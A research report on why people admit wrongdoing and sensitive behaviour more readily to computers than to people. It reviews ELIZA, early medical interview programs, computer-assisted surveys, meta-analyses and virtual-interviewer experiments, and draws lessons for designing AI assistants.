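# Why people disclose wrongdoing to machines, and what that means for the design of AI assistants

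## What does it mean to disclose wrongdoing to a machine, and how did the question arise?

People sometimes tell a computer things they would not tell another person. Most of these are merely embarrassing, such as how much they drink, but some concern harm. A user may type that they once hit a cyclist and drove on, or that they mean to hurt a former partner. Physicians and computer scientists first noticed this candour in the 1960s, when they built programs that could question a person, or respond to one, through a screen or typewriter. It has since become a practical problem for the companies that run assistants, which are general-purpose conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users can tell an assistant anything, and the company has to decide how the assistant should answer and whether to tell anyone else.

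### Candour and what gets in its way

Self-disclosure means telling another party something personal that they would not otherwise know. Mentioning a divorce to a new colleague is self-disclosure, but no longer wearing a wedding ring is not, even if colleagues guess the reason. Disclosure of wrongdoing is narrower. It means a user's statement about a harmful or illegal act of their own, past or continuing, or about harm they intend. Admitting to secretly reading a partner's diary counts, even though doing so may not be a crime.

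It is less obvious that a machine can be the "other party". A paper diary is not one, but a program that replies comes closer, at least from the user's point of view. The people who can read the program's records do qualify, though the user may not have them in mind.

Two further terms help explain why people hold back. Social desirability bias is the tendency to under-report bad behaviour and over-report good behaviour to look better, as when a patient who flosses once a month tells the dentist "most days". Fear of judgement is the expectation that a listener will think worse of the speaker, which makes people withhold or distort the truth. For example, a man who has lost the rent money at cards tells his sister only that he is a bit short this month. This fear is one cause of social desirability bias. People also keep quiet because they fear punishment, and a listener incapable of disapproval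 does not reduce that fear if the police can read the transcript.

Doctors may read what patients tell a computer, and some doctors think patients take this into account. In *A qualitative study examining the benefits and challenges of incorporating patient-reported outcome* questionnaires, a study of HIV care, one physician worried that patients might change what they said about drugs and alcohol once they learned that their doctors would see their answers, because many "don't want to displease their doctors". Another physician in the study understood that people are more honest with a computer. These views are impressions, and they could both be right.

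### Four kinds of disclosure

The right response to a disclosure depends on whether the harm is over and how firm any intention is. If a driver admits to scraping a parked car ten years ago and leaving no note, nobody needs protection from that past wrong now, though the driver may still owe somebody money. When a wrong is continuing, someone could still protect the victim, as when a carer admits to taking cash from an old man's drawer every week. A user who discloses a violent thought without a plan is describing their state of mind. For example, they might write after a quarrel that they keep picturing punching their brother-in-law, but say nothing to suggest that they will. A user who discloses an intention to harm says that they are going to do it, and may give a target, a means or a day.

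Real messages can be hard to sort into these categories. "I hit my son last night" describes a past act that may well happen again. An angry user may phrase a thought as a plan, and a user with a plan may phrase it as a joke. The distinctions still matter because confusing them can cause harm. A company that mistakes a passing thought for an intention may bring the police to the user's door. If it mistakes a weekly theft for a past act, the victim goes on losing money.

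Reporting other people's misconduct differs from disclosing one's own. An employee who exposes a manager's fraud has usually done nothing wrong, and risks retaliation more than shame. Disclosing suicidal thoughts is also different, because the person in danger is the speaker. Both are useful only for comparison, but the comparison with suicidal thoughts is close, because shame also keeps people from disclosing them and some of the earliest computer interviews dealt with suicide.

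### ELIZA and the secretary

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that carried on a typed conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained how the program worked, with the stated aim of making it look less impressive. The program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords from a separate list called a script. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template had rules for reassembling the parts as a reply. One template matched any sentence with "me" somewhere after "you". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program dropped the opening words, kept "hate" without using its meaning, and printed "What makes you think I hate you".

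In the best-known exchange, a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program discarded "Well" because it had found no keyword before the comma, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and printed "Your boyfriend made you come here." When a sentence had no keyword, the program printed either a remark with no content or a phrase it had stored earlier. Near the end of the same conversation, the user typed the single word "Bullies", and the program printed a question about whether this had anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword and reused a stored phrase, but to a reader the question looks like a therapist making a connection.

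The script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to keep talking by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. That assumption comes from the patient, and it preserves their "sense of being heard and understood" whether or not anyone has understood.

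The story that made ELIZA famous came afterwards. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes the two versions that Weizenbaum published. In 1967 he wrote that a secretary who had watched the work for a long time, and knew that ELIZA was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned round and asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum repeated the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* and concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

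"Delusional" seems too strong a word for this story. By Weizenbaum's own account, the secretary knew she was typing to a machine, and she wanted privacy from her boss. The story does not include what she typed, so we cannot tell whether she would have said the same to a friend or a doctor in private. It is an anecdote about confiding, and measuring candour would require asking people the same questions through a machine and through a human being, ideally with some way of checking the answers.

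The anecdote is also less well documented than its fame suggests. Berry and Ciston found differing versions of the boyfriend conversation in the archives. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along better with her father, and the mother in the published text does not appear. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the published text from several conversations and tidied it. Later writers have often treated the "young lady" of that text and the secretary as the same person, though they may not have been. Berry and Ciston believe the secretary did use the program, and in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name. A retelling by Richard Wallace, reproduced by Seton Hill University, adds that she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of every conversation. Weizenbaum's own words about her, as Berry and Ciston quote them, end with her request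 that he leave the room.

### The first computer interviews

The physician Warner Slack, at the University of Wisconsin, had a more mundane aim, which was to save doctors time in taking medical histories. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) described a program that showed questions about allergies on a screen. The patient answered by pressing one of four keys, and each answer determined the next question. Among 50 patients, the program produced better records of past allergies than physicians had, but less detailed records of current asthma. The better allergy records do not show that patients were more candid with the program, because a program that never skips a question will collect more than a hurried doctor even from patients with nothing to hide.

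Slack also noticed how patients talked to the computer, beginning with the first, an older man recovering from a heart attack. In *Cyber medicine*, Slack (1998) recalled that the man laughed and spoke aloud to the machine, praising and criticising it in terms Slack was sure the man would never have used to a doctor's face. Yet Slack was standing there and heard it all. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted her observer to leave, but for this patient it was apparently enough to be addressing the computer instead of the doctor.

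In 1968 Slack and Lawrence Van Cura published a paper on how patients reacted to being interviewed by a computer. Its main finding, as Slack later described it in *Cybermedicine* (2018), was that patients often said potentially embarrassing matters were easier to tell the computer than the doctor. This is evidence about how disclosure felt, not about whether those patients disclosed more. Secrecy does not fully explain their preference. According to Slack's 2000 review, *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, some patients were eager for their doctor to know but found it hard to say directly, and the computer let them avoid an awkward moment.

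John Greist, a psychiatrist at Wisconsin, and colleagues applied the method to suicide risk. In 1973 they reported on a computer interview that summarised each suicidal patient's condition and used a mathematical model to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide. The 22 patients who took the interview preferred it to talking to a physician. In a separate retrospective study, the program predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did. A comparison published the next year was more mixed, with the program doing better on patients who went on to make an attempt and slightly worse on those who did not. The numbers were small. Time's *A computer may know* described a comparison of 72 cases in which the program's success depended on three patients.

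That success may have come from the formula rather than from franker answers. Greist, Klein and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health*, observed that mathematical predictions had nearly always beaten clinicians' judgement, in diagnosis and prognosis as well. The patients' preference for the computer is better evidence of frankness, and Greist and colleagues thought that this preference was strongest on sensitive subjects. But people do not always disclose more to the listener they prefer. In *Kiosk versus In-person Screening for Alcohol and Drug Use*, a much later emergency-department study, patients were more likely to disclose risky use to a kiosk but said that they would rather talk to a person.

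The 1983 review also gives a reason for caution in extending these results to wrongdoing. Greist and colleagues judged that most psychiatric patients gave a computer information at least as reliable as what they gave clinicians. The exceptions included some patients with antisocial personality disorder, which clinicians diagnose partly from a history of deceiving or harming others.

The study from this period that came closest to measuring candour was done in Glasgow by Lucas, Mullin and colleagues (1977). *Psychiatrists and a Computer as Interrogators of Patients with Alcohol-Related Illnesses* covered 36 men on their first visit to an alcohol clinic. Each man had three interviews, two with psychiatrists and one with a computer, on 72 predefined points about consumption, behaviour and symptoms. Overall, the computer's findings agreed quite well with the psychiatrists', and the estimated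 error rates were nearly the same, between 10 and 12 per cent. But the median weekly intake they reported was 1.58 kilograms of pure alcohol to the computer and 1.19 kilograms to one of the psychiatrists, or roughly 200 British units of 8 grams against 150.

The same men answered every time, so the gap cannot come from comparing heavier drinkers with lighter ones. It is harder to tell whether the higher figure was more accurate, because the reports were compared with each other and not with what the men actually drank. Men at an alcohol clinic probably understate their drinking more often than they exaggerate it. But someone who goes through the same questions three times may remember more as he goes, and someone at a keyboard may estimate differently. Drinking is also at most an analogy for wrongdoing, because a man may be ashamed to admit to it, but he is not admitting to harming anyone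 else. Later survey experiments, with larger samples and random assignment, asked about plainly illegal acts.

### What an assistant adds

These interviews used only questions and replies written in advance. Slack gives an example from a later interview for hospital staff in Boston, which asked whether life had sometimes seemed not worth living in the past month. Employees could choose "yes", "no", "maybe", "don't understand" or "skip it". The 106 employees who chose "yes" saw a fixed message with telephone numbers and a promise of confidentiality. None of the five choices let an employee say that somebody else was in danger. According to Slack, about half of the employees said in the same interview that they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked.

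Users of an AI assistant can raise any subject in their own words, and the assistant generates a reply that nobody wrote beforehand. A user may admit wrongdoing halfway through a request for help with a letter, even though no designer planned a question about it.

An assistant also has a persona, the character it presents through its name, tone, warmth and apparent humanness. ELIZA had a thin one, and the allergy program had little more than a few jokes. Before assistants, *virtual interviewers*, on-screen characters that ask questions aloud and react to the answers, had fuller personas. *The Limits of Computation* suggests that the ability to create personas probably led OpenAI to make ChatGPT a chatbot in 2022. If people confide in machines because no person is there, a more humanlike character could make them more guarded. It could also make them feel better understood, which kept ELIZA's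 users typing.

Systems also differ in what they keep after a conversation ends. Memory is a product feature that carries information from one conversation into later ones. ELIZA could bring back a phrase from earlier in the same session, whereas an assistant with memory may bring up an admission months later. The company may also keep logs of what users typed, even if the assistant has no memory of the conversation. By contrast, Greist and colleagues described early interview programs that let patients finish answering before deciding who could use the information. A patient could allow its use for treatment but not for research, or delete the whole interview.

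## Do people admit more wrongdoing to a computer than to a person or on paper?

People usually admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer. The difference between a computer and a paper form is much smaller, and for crimes it could be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about drugs, violence and sex, whose designers had good reason to distrust what people told interviewers. *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (Turner, Ku and colleagues, 1998) cites an estimate that face-to-face interviews had captured only 35 per cent of the abortions performed in the United States.

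### Answering through headphones

Turner and colleagues tested audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, or ACASI. The respondent reads each question on a laptop while hearing a recording of it through headphones, and answers by pressing a numbered key. The program picks the next question based on the answer, so someone who says they have never used cocaine is not asked how often they use it. Nobody else in the room hears the questions, and nobody reacts to the answers. Like Slack's allergy program, the software follows a fixed script.

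People answering questions on a computer are not always alone. *Exploring racial/ethnic differences in substance use*, a study of young people in the juvenile justice system, used ACASI in a private office. Justice staff stayed out, but a research assistant remained in the room to answer questions.

That study also gives two reasons for using ACASI that are unrelated to candour. Many high-risk adolescents read poorly, and many get lost in paper forms with instructions like "if no, skip to question 14". ACASI plays a recording of each question and does the skipping automatically. This makes comparisons with paper harder to interpret, because a boy who misreads a question about heroin may fail to report using it without meaning to hide it.

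### The boys of 1995

In the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to answer by computer (ACASI) or on a self-completed paper questionnaire. Reports of sex with another male, injecting drugs and sexual contact with people who injected drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. According to IGF Culture Watch's *Kinsey, Computers and Kids* (1999), 1.5 per cent of boys reported sex with another male on paper, and boys using the computer were almost four times as likely to report it.

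These ratios are large, but the behaviours are rare. If half the sample had answered on paper, 1.5 per cent of that half would be about 13 boys, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. Turner and colleagues also found increases for several other risk behaviours. Prevention experts quoted in Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) worried that national statistics on drug use and violence were too low. But the threefold increases concerned sex and needles, so they are a poor guide to how many more boys would admit to violence.

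The experiment compared boys who answered on a computer with boys who wrote their answers on a paper form. It therefore did not test the conclusion in POZ's *Say What*, a magazine item on the findings, that American boys were more at ease confessing to a computer than to a person.

Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith had come closer to testing it two years earlier. In *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), they assigned more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, to three kinds of interview. In one, an interviewer read the questions from a laptop and typed in the answers. In another, respondents read the questions and typed the answers themselves. The rest used ACASI. Every interview used a computer, so the experiment isolated the effect of having to say the answer to somebody. More people admitted to using illegal drugs when they typed their own answers, especially with ACASI.

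The size of this effect varies with the subject. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites a review by Tourangeau and Ting Yan of seven studies of illegal drug use, in which reports typically rose by a factor of 1.3 when people filled in the answers themselves. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, a review of 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, found that people using ACASI were more likely than those facing an interviewer to report multiple partners, transactional sex and forced sex. For condom use and anal sex, some results showed more reporting with ACASI and others showed less.

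### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate, have produced mixed results. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 studies published between 1969 and 1994 and found that people disclosed more on computers. *A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion* (1999), by the same two researchers with Richman and Drasgow, found little difference between computers and paper. Dodou and de Winter (2014) reported the finding in their title, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) found that people admitted more on computers than on paper.

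| Meta-analysis | Computer compared with | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Interviewers and paper | Anything personal, from criminal records to consumer complaints | More disclosure on computers: 0.62 standard deviations against interviewers, 0.20 against paper |
| Richman and colleagues | Interviewers and paper | Mainly personality and social desirability scales | Against paper, a small difference that was mostly not significant |
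| Dodou and de Winter | Paper | Social desirability scales | No difference |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper | Drug use, sex, delinquency, victimisation | 1.19 times as many admissions on computers |

Weisband and Kiesler's overall figure of 0.33 standard deviations averages two quite different comparisons. The gap between computers and interviewers was 0.62, and the gap between computers and paper forms was 0.20. If disclosure follows a bell curve, the typical person at a computer discloses more than about 73 per cent of people who face an interviewer and 58 per cent of people who fill in a paper form, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The overall figure therefore overstates the effect for paper forms and understates it for interviewers.

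Their figures are also rough. Results varied so much between studies that Weisband and Kiesler tried removing six outliers, which reduced the overall gap from 0.33 to 0.21. The gap was largest in studies published up to 1982, at 0.63, and was much smaller by 1992–1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had grown used to computers, or less in awe of them. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers best, than among other adults.

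The two meta-analyses from 2014 seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. On a social desirability scale, people say whether statements such as "I am always polite, even to rude people" apply to them. Hardly anyone is always polite, so researchers treat a high score as a sign of self-flattery, although a few respondents may really be that courteous. The answers couldn't get anyone into trouble, so a man might claim perfect manners both on paper and on a screen but admit to using heroin only on the screen.

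The best evidence for this explanation comes from Gnambs and Kaspar's own later meta-analysis, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*. They compared computers with paper again, this time using scales of social desirability, personality and psychopathology, and found an overall difference of 0.01, which is practically nothing. This differs from their earlier result, most likely because they had switched from behaviour to scales.

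### What the ratios mean for crime

Gnambs and Kaspar pooled 460 results from 48 samples, mostly of adolescents and young adults. They reported an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds are the number of people who admit an act divided by the number who do not. If 10 per cent admit it on paper, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111, and an odds ratio of 1.5 raises them to 0.167. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a percentage, and 0.167 divided by 1.167 is about 14 per cent. An increase of half in the odds therefore means, in this example, that only about four more people in every hundred admit the act.

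The formula that Gnambs and Kaspar print divides the percentage who admit an act on the computer by the percentage who admit it on paper, which gives a ratio of percentages, not an odds ratio. By that formula, 1.5 would turn 10 per cent into 15. The two measures differ little for rare acts, but for something that half the sample admits on paper, such as drinking, 1.5 means 60 per cent on the computer if it is a true odds ratio and 75 per cent if it is a ratio of percentages. Their overall result of 1.19 turns 10 per cent into just under 12 by either measure.

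The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It was 1.14 for delinquency, which included carrying weapons, drink-driving, shoplifting and assault. That would raise a reporting rate of 10 per cent to about 11, and the margin of error ran from a very slight decrease to an increase of about a third. Only 12 of the 48 samples had asked about delinquency. Gomes, Farrington and colleagues (2022) observed in *The impact of modes of administration on self-reports of offending* that experiments of this kind on offending are very scarce, and that their results conflict with what researchers know about sensitive questions in general.

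Teenagers may be less ashamed of some offences than adults expect. Gnambs and Kaspar used a large American survey of adolescents to rank 15 behaviours by how many people left the question blank for each person who answered yes. Fighting was the least sensitive, below marijuana and cigarettes, while heroin was near the top. Answering on a computer made more difference for the more sensitive behaviours. The ranking is crude, because dividing by the number of yeses makes any rare behaviour look sensitive, but teenagers who are proud of a fight would still not need privacy to report it.

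Privacy in the room seemed to matter more than the recorded voice, which made no measurable difference. In Gnambs and Kaspar's model, the ratio was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people with other test takers nearby. In some classrooms the effect reversed. Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998), in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, gave 368 adolescents questions about drugs, crime, sex and abuse, either on paper or on a computer. Students who answered on paper reported more of most things, and computer users who sat very close to others reported least. A neighbour can read an upright screen more easily than a sheet of paper under someone's arm. At home, the computer may hide answers better. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment in which people admitted less on paper when family members were nearby, but not on a computer.

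Gnambs and Kaspar also excluded every study that could link sensitive answers to a named person, because earlier research suggested that people admitted more on a computer only when the survey was anonymous. Someone logged in to an assistant with their usual email address may be in much the same position as the people in those excluded studies.

### Are the extra admissions true?

Survey researchers generally assume that the method that produces more admissions is more accurate, which Tourangeau and Yan named the "more is better" assumption. It is reasonable for most shameful acts, since people have more reason to deny them than to invent them. But some teenagers boast about things they haven't done, and some people press the wrong key. Even a few false admissions can badly distort the estimate when the act is rare. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have injected drugs and all of them say so. If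 one in a hundred of the others also says yes, as a joke or by mistake, about half the admissions are false.

Gnambs and Kaspar describe three studies that checked people's answers against other evidence. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau compared former students' accounts of their academic performance with university records, and found that people hid bad grades less often in a web survey than in a telephone interview. Hewett and colleagues found that sexual behaviour reported through ACASI predicted actual infections better than behaviour reported to an interviewer. In Thailand, van Griensven and colleagues tested people for drugs and found that answers given on a computer matched the test results better than answers given on paper.

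The wider evidence is mixed. The review of studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa found five comparisons that checked answers against biological tests. Three showed no significant difference between audio computer-assisted self-interviews (ACASI) and face-to-face interviews, one favoured ACASI, and one favoured face-to-face interviews. So people can report more sexual partners to a computer without their answers matching test results any better.

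Testing for infection is a limited way to check what people say about their sexual history. A positive test can reveal that someone falsely denied having sex. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health* notes that some young people with a sexually transmitted infection say they have never had sex. Even then, the denial may be true, since HIV can pass from mother to child. A negative test cannot show that someone falsely reported having sex, because most people who have sex do not catch an infection from any one partner.

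Tourangeau and Smith checked accuracy without a laboratory test by comparing how many opposite-sex partners men and women reported. Men in surveys usually report many more than women do, but in a whole population with roughly equal numbers of each, the averages should be about the same, because every new couple adds one partner to both totals. The gap narrowed when people typed their own answers, which suggests greater accuracy, though it doesn't show whose answers improved. Tourangeau and Smith also found that people reported fewer partners when the answer choices were mostly low numbers, so the design of a question can change what people admit even when no interviewer hears the answers.

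Lelkes and colleagues (2012), whose work Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, found that complete anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour but made their reports less accurate. This may be because people take less care over answers they cannot be held accountable for.

None of these checks concerned an act against another person. Researchers can compare reported grades with university records and test for traces of cocaine, but they have no similar test for whether someone has hit another person. Police records can expose a false denial of an arrest but can't confirm a theft that nobody noticed, and such surveys are in large part meant to find unnoticed offences. Most of the extra people who admit a crime to a computer are plausibly telling the truth, but researchers have had to infer this from studies of drugs, sex and grades.

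### When an AI asks the questions

ACASI can ask only follow-up questions written in advance. AI interviewers can compose new ones, and researchers have begun to use them for surveys, including some on sensitive subjects. So far these studies provide more evidence about how respondents felt than about what they admitted.

*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) described an AI that interviewed people by phone, asking about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with it as with a human interviewer, but none in the first round of the survey and only six in the second said they were more comfortable. Comfort is also a poor measure of how much people admit. The emergency-department patients disclosed more to a kiosk but said they would rather talk to a person.

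People may not tell an AI interviewer that they are uncomfortable, either. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examined the interviews that people had rated least comfortable. Those who disclosed little were especially uneasy about discussing subjects such as discrimination in detail, but they often mentioned this only in the survey afterwards.

None of this work tests candour directly. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests that people may be more forthcoming in automated surveys, but three of the four studies it cites for this date from 2008 or earlier. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) planned to examine whether people gave more authentic opinions to an AI by typing than by speaking, but left the analysis to anyone who wanted to use its data. Even that comparison would have covered only AI interviews and relied on respondents' own ratings of their accuracy.

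A presentation published by the World Bank describes a more promising plan for comparing honesty with AI and human interviewers. It includes a randomised-response question, which protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Out of 100 people, about 50 will say yes because of the coin. If 60 say yes, the other 10 came from the 50 who had to tell the truth, so about 20 per cent have done what the question asks about. Researchers could then ask other people the same question directly. If 15 per cent admitted it to the AI and 10 per cent to a human interviewer, the AI result would be closer to the estimate, but would still miss a quarter of those who had done it.

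## What did experiments with virtual interviewers and chatbots find?

People seem to worry less about the impression they make when they believe only a computer is listening, but it is much less certain that they reveal more. Some experiments with animated interviewers and chatbots found more candour, some found no difference, and several found that people told a human more. Unlike the survey programs, virtual interviewers and chatbots respond to what people tell them, so these experiments are closer to what happens when someone confides in an assistant.

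### Ellie and the colleague next door

In the best-known experiment, published in 2014, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and Louis-Philippe Morency of the University of Southern California and Aisha King of Bard College had people talk to Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. According to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), the participants talked to Ellie as if they were checking in at a clinic or hospital. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where they came from, then asked about sleep and other symptoms, and ended with more cheerful questions, such as what they were most proud of. Between questions, Ellie could nod, ask for more detail or say "I'm sorry to hear that".

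Before the interview, the experimenter told some participants that artificial intelligence ran Ellie. The experimenter told the others that Ellie was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them on a screen and choose Ellie's lines from a set of recordings. Both groups were promised anonymity and told that nobody else would be in the room with them.

The researchers separately varied whether software or a hidden human operator actually controlled Ellie. The operator decided when Ellie should speak, nod or sympathise, and was not supposed to know which explanation the participant had heard.

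When patients' candour differs between a computer and a doctor, the reason could be that the doctor understands more, that the doctor reacts differently, or that the patient knows a person is listening. The Ellie experiment separated what people believed from how Ellie behaved. Some people who thought a woman was watching them were really talking to software, and some who thought they were talking to software had a person choosing Ellie's replies. The experiment could therefore test whether candour varied with what people had been told, which would show an effect of belief, and whether it varied with who was really in control, which would show an effect of Ellie's behaviour.

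*It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the same year, reports the questionnaire results. It has the same four authors and number of recruits as the journal article, and it quotes remarks from participants that also appear in Abrams's account of that article. The two papers therefore describe the same experiment, and the second does not count as a replication.

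After the interview, participants rated statements about how much they had feared the interviewer's opinion, such as worrying that it would notice their shortcomings. They also completed a scale of impression management, which means trying to look good to others. Like social desirability scales in surveys, it consists of flattering claims such as "I never regret my decisions".

| Average score | Told that a computer ran Ellie | Told that a person ran Ellie | Software really ran Ellie | A person really ran Ellie |
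|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Usability of the system (out of 100) | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed that a computer ran Ellie were less afraid and did less to make themselves look good. Whether software or a human operator actually ran Ellie made no significant difference to either score. It affected how usable people found the system, probably because the software made more mistakes than the operators, but those mistakes apparently did not make people more guarded.

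The effect on fear is smaller than Gratch and colleagues report. They give an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages, standard errors and test statistic imply about 0.4. With an effect of 0.75, the typical person in the computer group would have been less afraid than 77 per cent of the other group. With 0.4, it would be about 65 per cent. For impression management they give 0.37, which only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody seems to have been very frightened. The original fear questionnaire has eight statements scored from 1 to 5. If the researchers used all eight, even the people who thought someone was watching averaged about 2.3 per statement, which is closer to disagreeing than to agreeing that they had been afraid.

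The journal article added two measures that did not rely on self-report. People who believed that Ellie was automated showed sadness more intensely on their faces, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. These measures are useful because someone can feel at ease and still say little. The observers' ratings are the more direct measure of disclosure, since a person can look sad without saying why.

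A stranger who listens from another room and controls a virtual interviewer is also not much like a doctor. One participant complained, "It was weird, like, I don't even know these people," but might have talked freely to somebody across a desk. The experiment is good evidence that an unseen audience makes people more guarded, but it falls well short of supporting Abrams's opening claim that the best listener for a patient is a computer. Researchers later analysed video of the interviews in both groups, and the groups differed in whether they believed someone was listening during the interview.

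The researchers also excluded 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled Ellie. That left 154 of the 239 participants, so roughly 64 must have given the wrong answer. Nine more sessions were excluded because the software failed. Removing people who did not believe the explanation makes sense in a study of belief, but it partly undoes the random assignment. Someone who talked to clumsy software and still believed that a woman was operating it may have been more trusting, or more self-conscious, than someone who did not believe it.

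### What soldiers told Ellie

American service members have a more concrete reason to keep quiet than volunteers from Craigslist. After a deployment, they answer questions about their mental health on an official form that becomes part of their military health record. Admitting to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) may hurt their chances of getting certain postings or a security clearance.

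In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each was asked about three core symptoms: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders of what had happened, and being constantly on guard. They each answered on the official form, on an anonymised copy and in a conversation with Ellie. The 24 people with usable results reported a total of 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymised copy and 19 to Ellie.

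The gap between 8 and 19 is more interesting because neither set of answers would go into a military record. Lucas and colleagues concluded that Ellie's friendly manner had drawn out symptoms that anonymity alone had not. But the questions also differed. The form had yes-or-no questions about the effects, in the past month, of an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it still troubled the person. Ellie asked people to talk about any bad dreams or recurring thoughts, and two coders later decided whether each answer counted as a symptom. One answer counted as avoidance came from someone who tried to leave early and not to talk to "those people", and many people without PTSD could say something similar. Everyone had also filled in the anonymised form before meeting Ellie, so they had already had time to think about the questions.

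Anonymity alone made surprisingly little difference if fear of the official record was what kept people quiet. A much larger study by Warner and colleagues, which Lucas and colleagues cite, found that people reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on anonymous forms as on official ones. A sample of 24 people is too small to settle the question.

A second study fixed the problem of wording by having 126 serving members and veterans answer Ellie's questions on an anonymised form and then in conversation. The gap shrank to about one extra symptom for every six people, with an average of 1.21 symptoms reported to Ellie and 1.05 on the form. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100.

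The difference was clear only among the half who scored lower on a separate PTSD checklist. They reported 0.53 symptoms to Ellie and 0.17 on the form, while the other half reported 1.92 and 1.95. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Ellie may have detected people who hide their symptoms on questionnaires. That is possible, but an open question also makes the most difference for people with mild symptoms. Someone who has had one bad night this month might tick "no" on a form but describe the night at length when asked to talk about it.

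Serving members reported far fewer symptoms than veterans, on average 0.16 against 1.27, and Ellie did not measurably narrow that gap. The serving members may have been healthier. They also had more to lose and may not have trusted the promise of confidentiality. If so, a sympathetic character did little to reassure them. Neither study included a human interviewer, so both provide evidence only about Ellie and forms.

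### When people told a person more

Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) compared a virtual agent with a human interviewer in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*. Each of 55 Japanese university students had two interviews about their mental health, in random order, one with a female virtual agent and one with a male clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. Despite the paper's title, the psychologist did better on most measures. The students felt much more rapport with him and told him more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social anxiety.

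Some of this probably came from differences between the interviews. The psychologist asked about the student's whole life and took longer, while the agent asked mainly about current symptoms. Yokotani and colleagues adjusted the psychologist's diagnoses to cover the same period as the agent's, but a long conversation with a skilled questioner still gives people more chances to mention something.

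The two came out about equal on alcohol overall, though they often disagreed about individual students. The agent missed three students who had blacked out from drinking in the past year. Yokotani and colleagues think some students may not have regarded a blackout as a problem, and so said no, without hiding anything, when the agent asked about problems with alcohol. The same could happen with wrongdoing, since a man who does not consider grabbing his wife's arm violent can sincerely say he has never been violent.

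Four students described a more serious eating disorder to the agent than to the psychologist. One woman told only the agent that her periods had stopped. Another told the agent about bingeing more than twice a week but told the psychologist it was once in six months, and a third mentioned bingeing only to the agent. The fourth, a man with anorexia, gave his weight as under 51 kilograms to the agent and over 52 to the psychologist, though food or clothing might explain the difference. Yokotani and colleagues suspect that the students found it easier to discuss their bodies with a female character than with a male psychologist. Because the study used only one agent and one psychologist, it can't show whether the agent's being a machine mattered more than its female appearance.

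Faust and Artstein, at the institute that created Ellie, compared interviews about psychological distress conducted by a human with interviews conducted by an animated character under a person's control, in *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers*. People talked substantially less to the character and said "um" and "uh" about twice as often. A short answer can reveal more than a long one, but these people did not sound especially relaxed.

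Three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, had similar results. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) later analysed the recordings. Each participant answered questions on topics such as money, family and health from a person, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. The robot and the speaker followed a script. Overall, participants disclosed more to the person. None of the topics required them to admit anything discreditable, so they had less to fear from a human listener than someone with a guilty secret would.

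### With and without a face

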